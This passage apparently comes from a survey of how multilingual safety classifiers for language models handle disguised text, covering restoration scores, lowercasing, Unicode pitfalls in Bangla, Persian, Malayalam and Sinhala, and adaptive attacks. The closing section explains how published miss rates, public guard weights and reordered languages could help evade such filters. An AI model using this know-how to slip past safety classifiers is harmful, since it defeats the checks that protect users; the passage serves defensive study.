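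Lee and colleagues tested a similar repair by asking models to restore their altered neutral sentences. They scored the results with chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. Native speakers scored 82, GPT-4.1 scored 53 with five examples in its prompt, and three open models scored 34 to 40 after training on the task. On 144 disguised reviews from real websites, the open models scored 22 to 31. Lee and colleagues didn't run a toxicity classifier on the restored text, so it is unclear how good a restoration has to be for a classifier to work on it.

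Some alterations can be undone with a simple rule. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which has no normalization step, wrongly flags 19.3% of harmless requests with random capitals and misses 13.6% of harmful ones. Converting the requests to lower case would make them identical to the lower-case versions in the same test, reducing false alarms to 3.3% and misses to 4.6%. This would not help with Bangla or Tamil, which have no capital letters.

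Text-cleaning rules made for English can change the meaning of words in other scripts. A common rule deletes accents, which turns "café" into "cafe" and does little harm. But Unicode puts some Bangla vowel signs in the same class of marks as accents, so the rule would turn ফুল ("flower") into ফল ("fruit").

Invisible characters cause a similar problem. People can hide a word from a filter by putting them inside it, so a developer may delete them all. But two of these characters, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, control how neighboring letters connect. *Unicode Identifiers and Syntax*, a Unicode Consortium annex, names Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala as languages that need them.

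| Language | With the invisible character | After deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | نامه‌ای ("a letter") | نامهای ("names of") |
| Malayalam, older encoding | അവന്‍ ("he") | അവന് ("to him") |
| Sinhala | ශ්‍රී (the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka") | ශ්රී (the letters no longer join) |

Malayalam has had separate characters for such final consonants since 2008, but older text still uses the joiner. The annex also describes where the two characters affect how a word looks, so a developer could keep them there and delete them elsewhere. A classifier should receive text cleaned in the same way during training and in use, so that the cleaning doesn't itself make the text differ from what the classifier was trained on.

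### Adversaries who know the defence

None of these experiments tested a safety classifier against alterations tailored to defeat it. Lee and colleagues used fixed rules, and the mixed-language prompts for MrGuard and *CREST* did not depend on the classifier's responses. Oblakov and colleagues state that they didn't test adaptive attacks. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's weights are public, so anyone can test any number of versions of a message against it on their own computer.

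The published error rates would help an adversary even without a search. HiveTraceGuard-Pro misses 12.3% of altered harmful requests on average, but 30.7% after informal rewriting. Someone who tried all eight alterations would succeed with at least 30.7% of the requests. The rate could be as high as 98.6%, the sum of the eight miss rates, if no two alterations worked on the same request. Oblakov and colleagues could narrow this range by counting the requests that the guard misses in at least one form.

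X-Guard's special rule has a different weakness. An adversary who knew about it could avoid it by arranging the languages in another way. The experiment closest to a proper test is the adversarial training of Bangla sentiment classifiers. The attacks searched for errors in the hardened models themselves, and the strongest attack still changed more than half of the models' correct labels.
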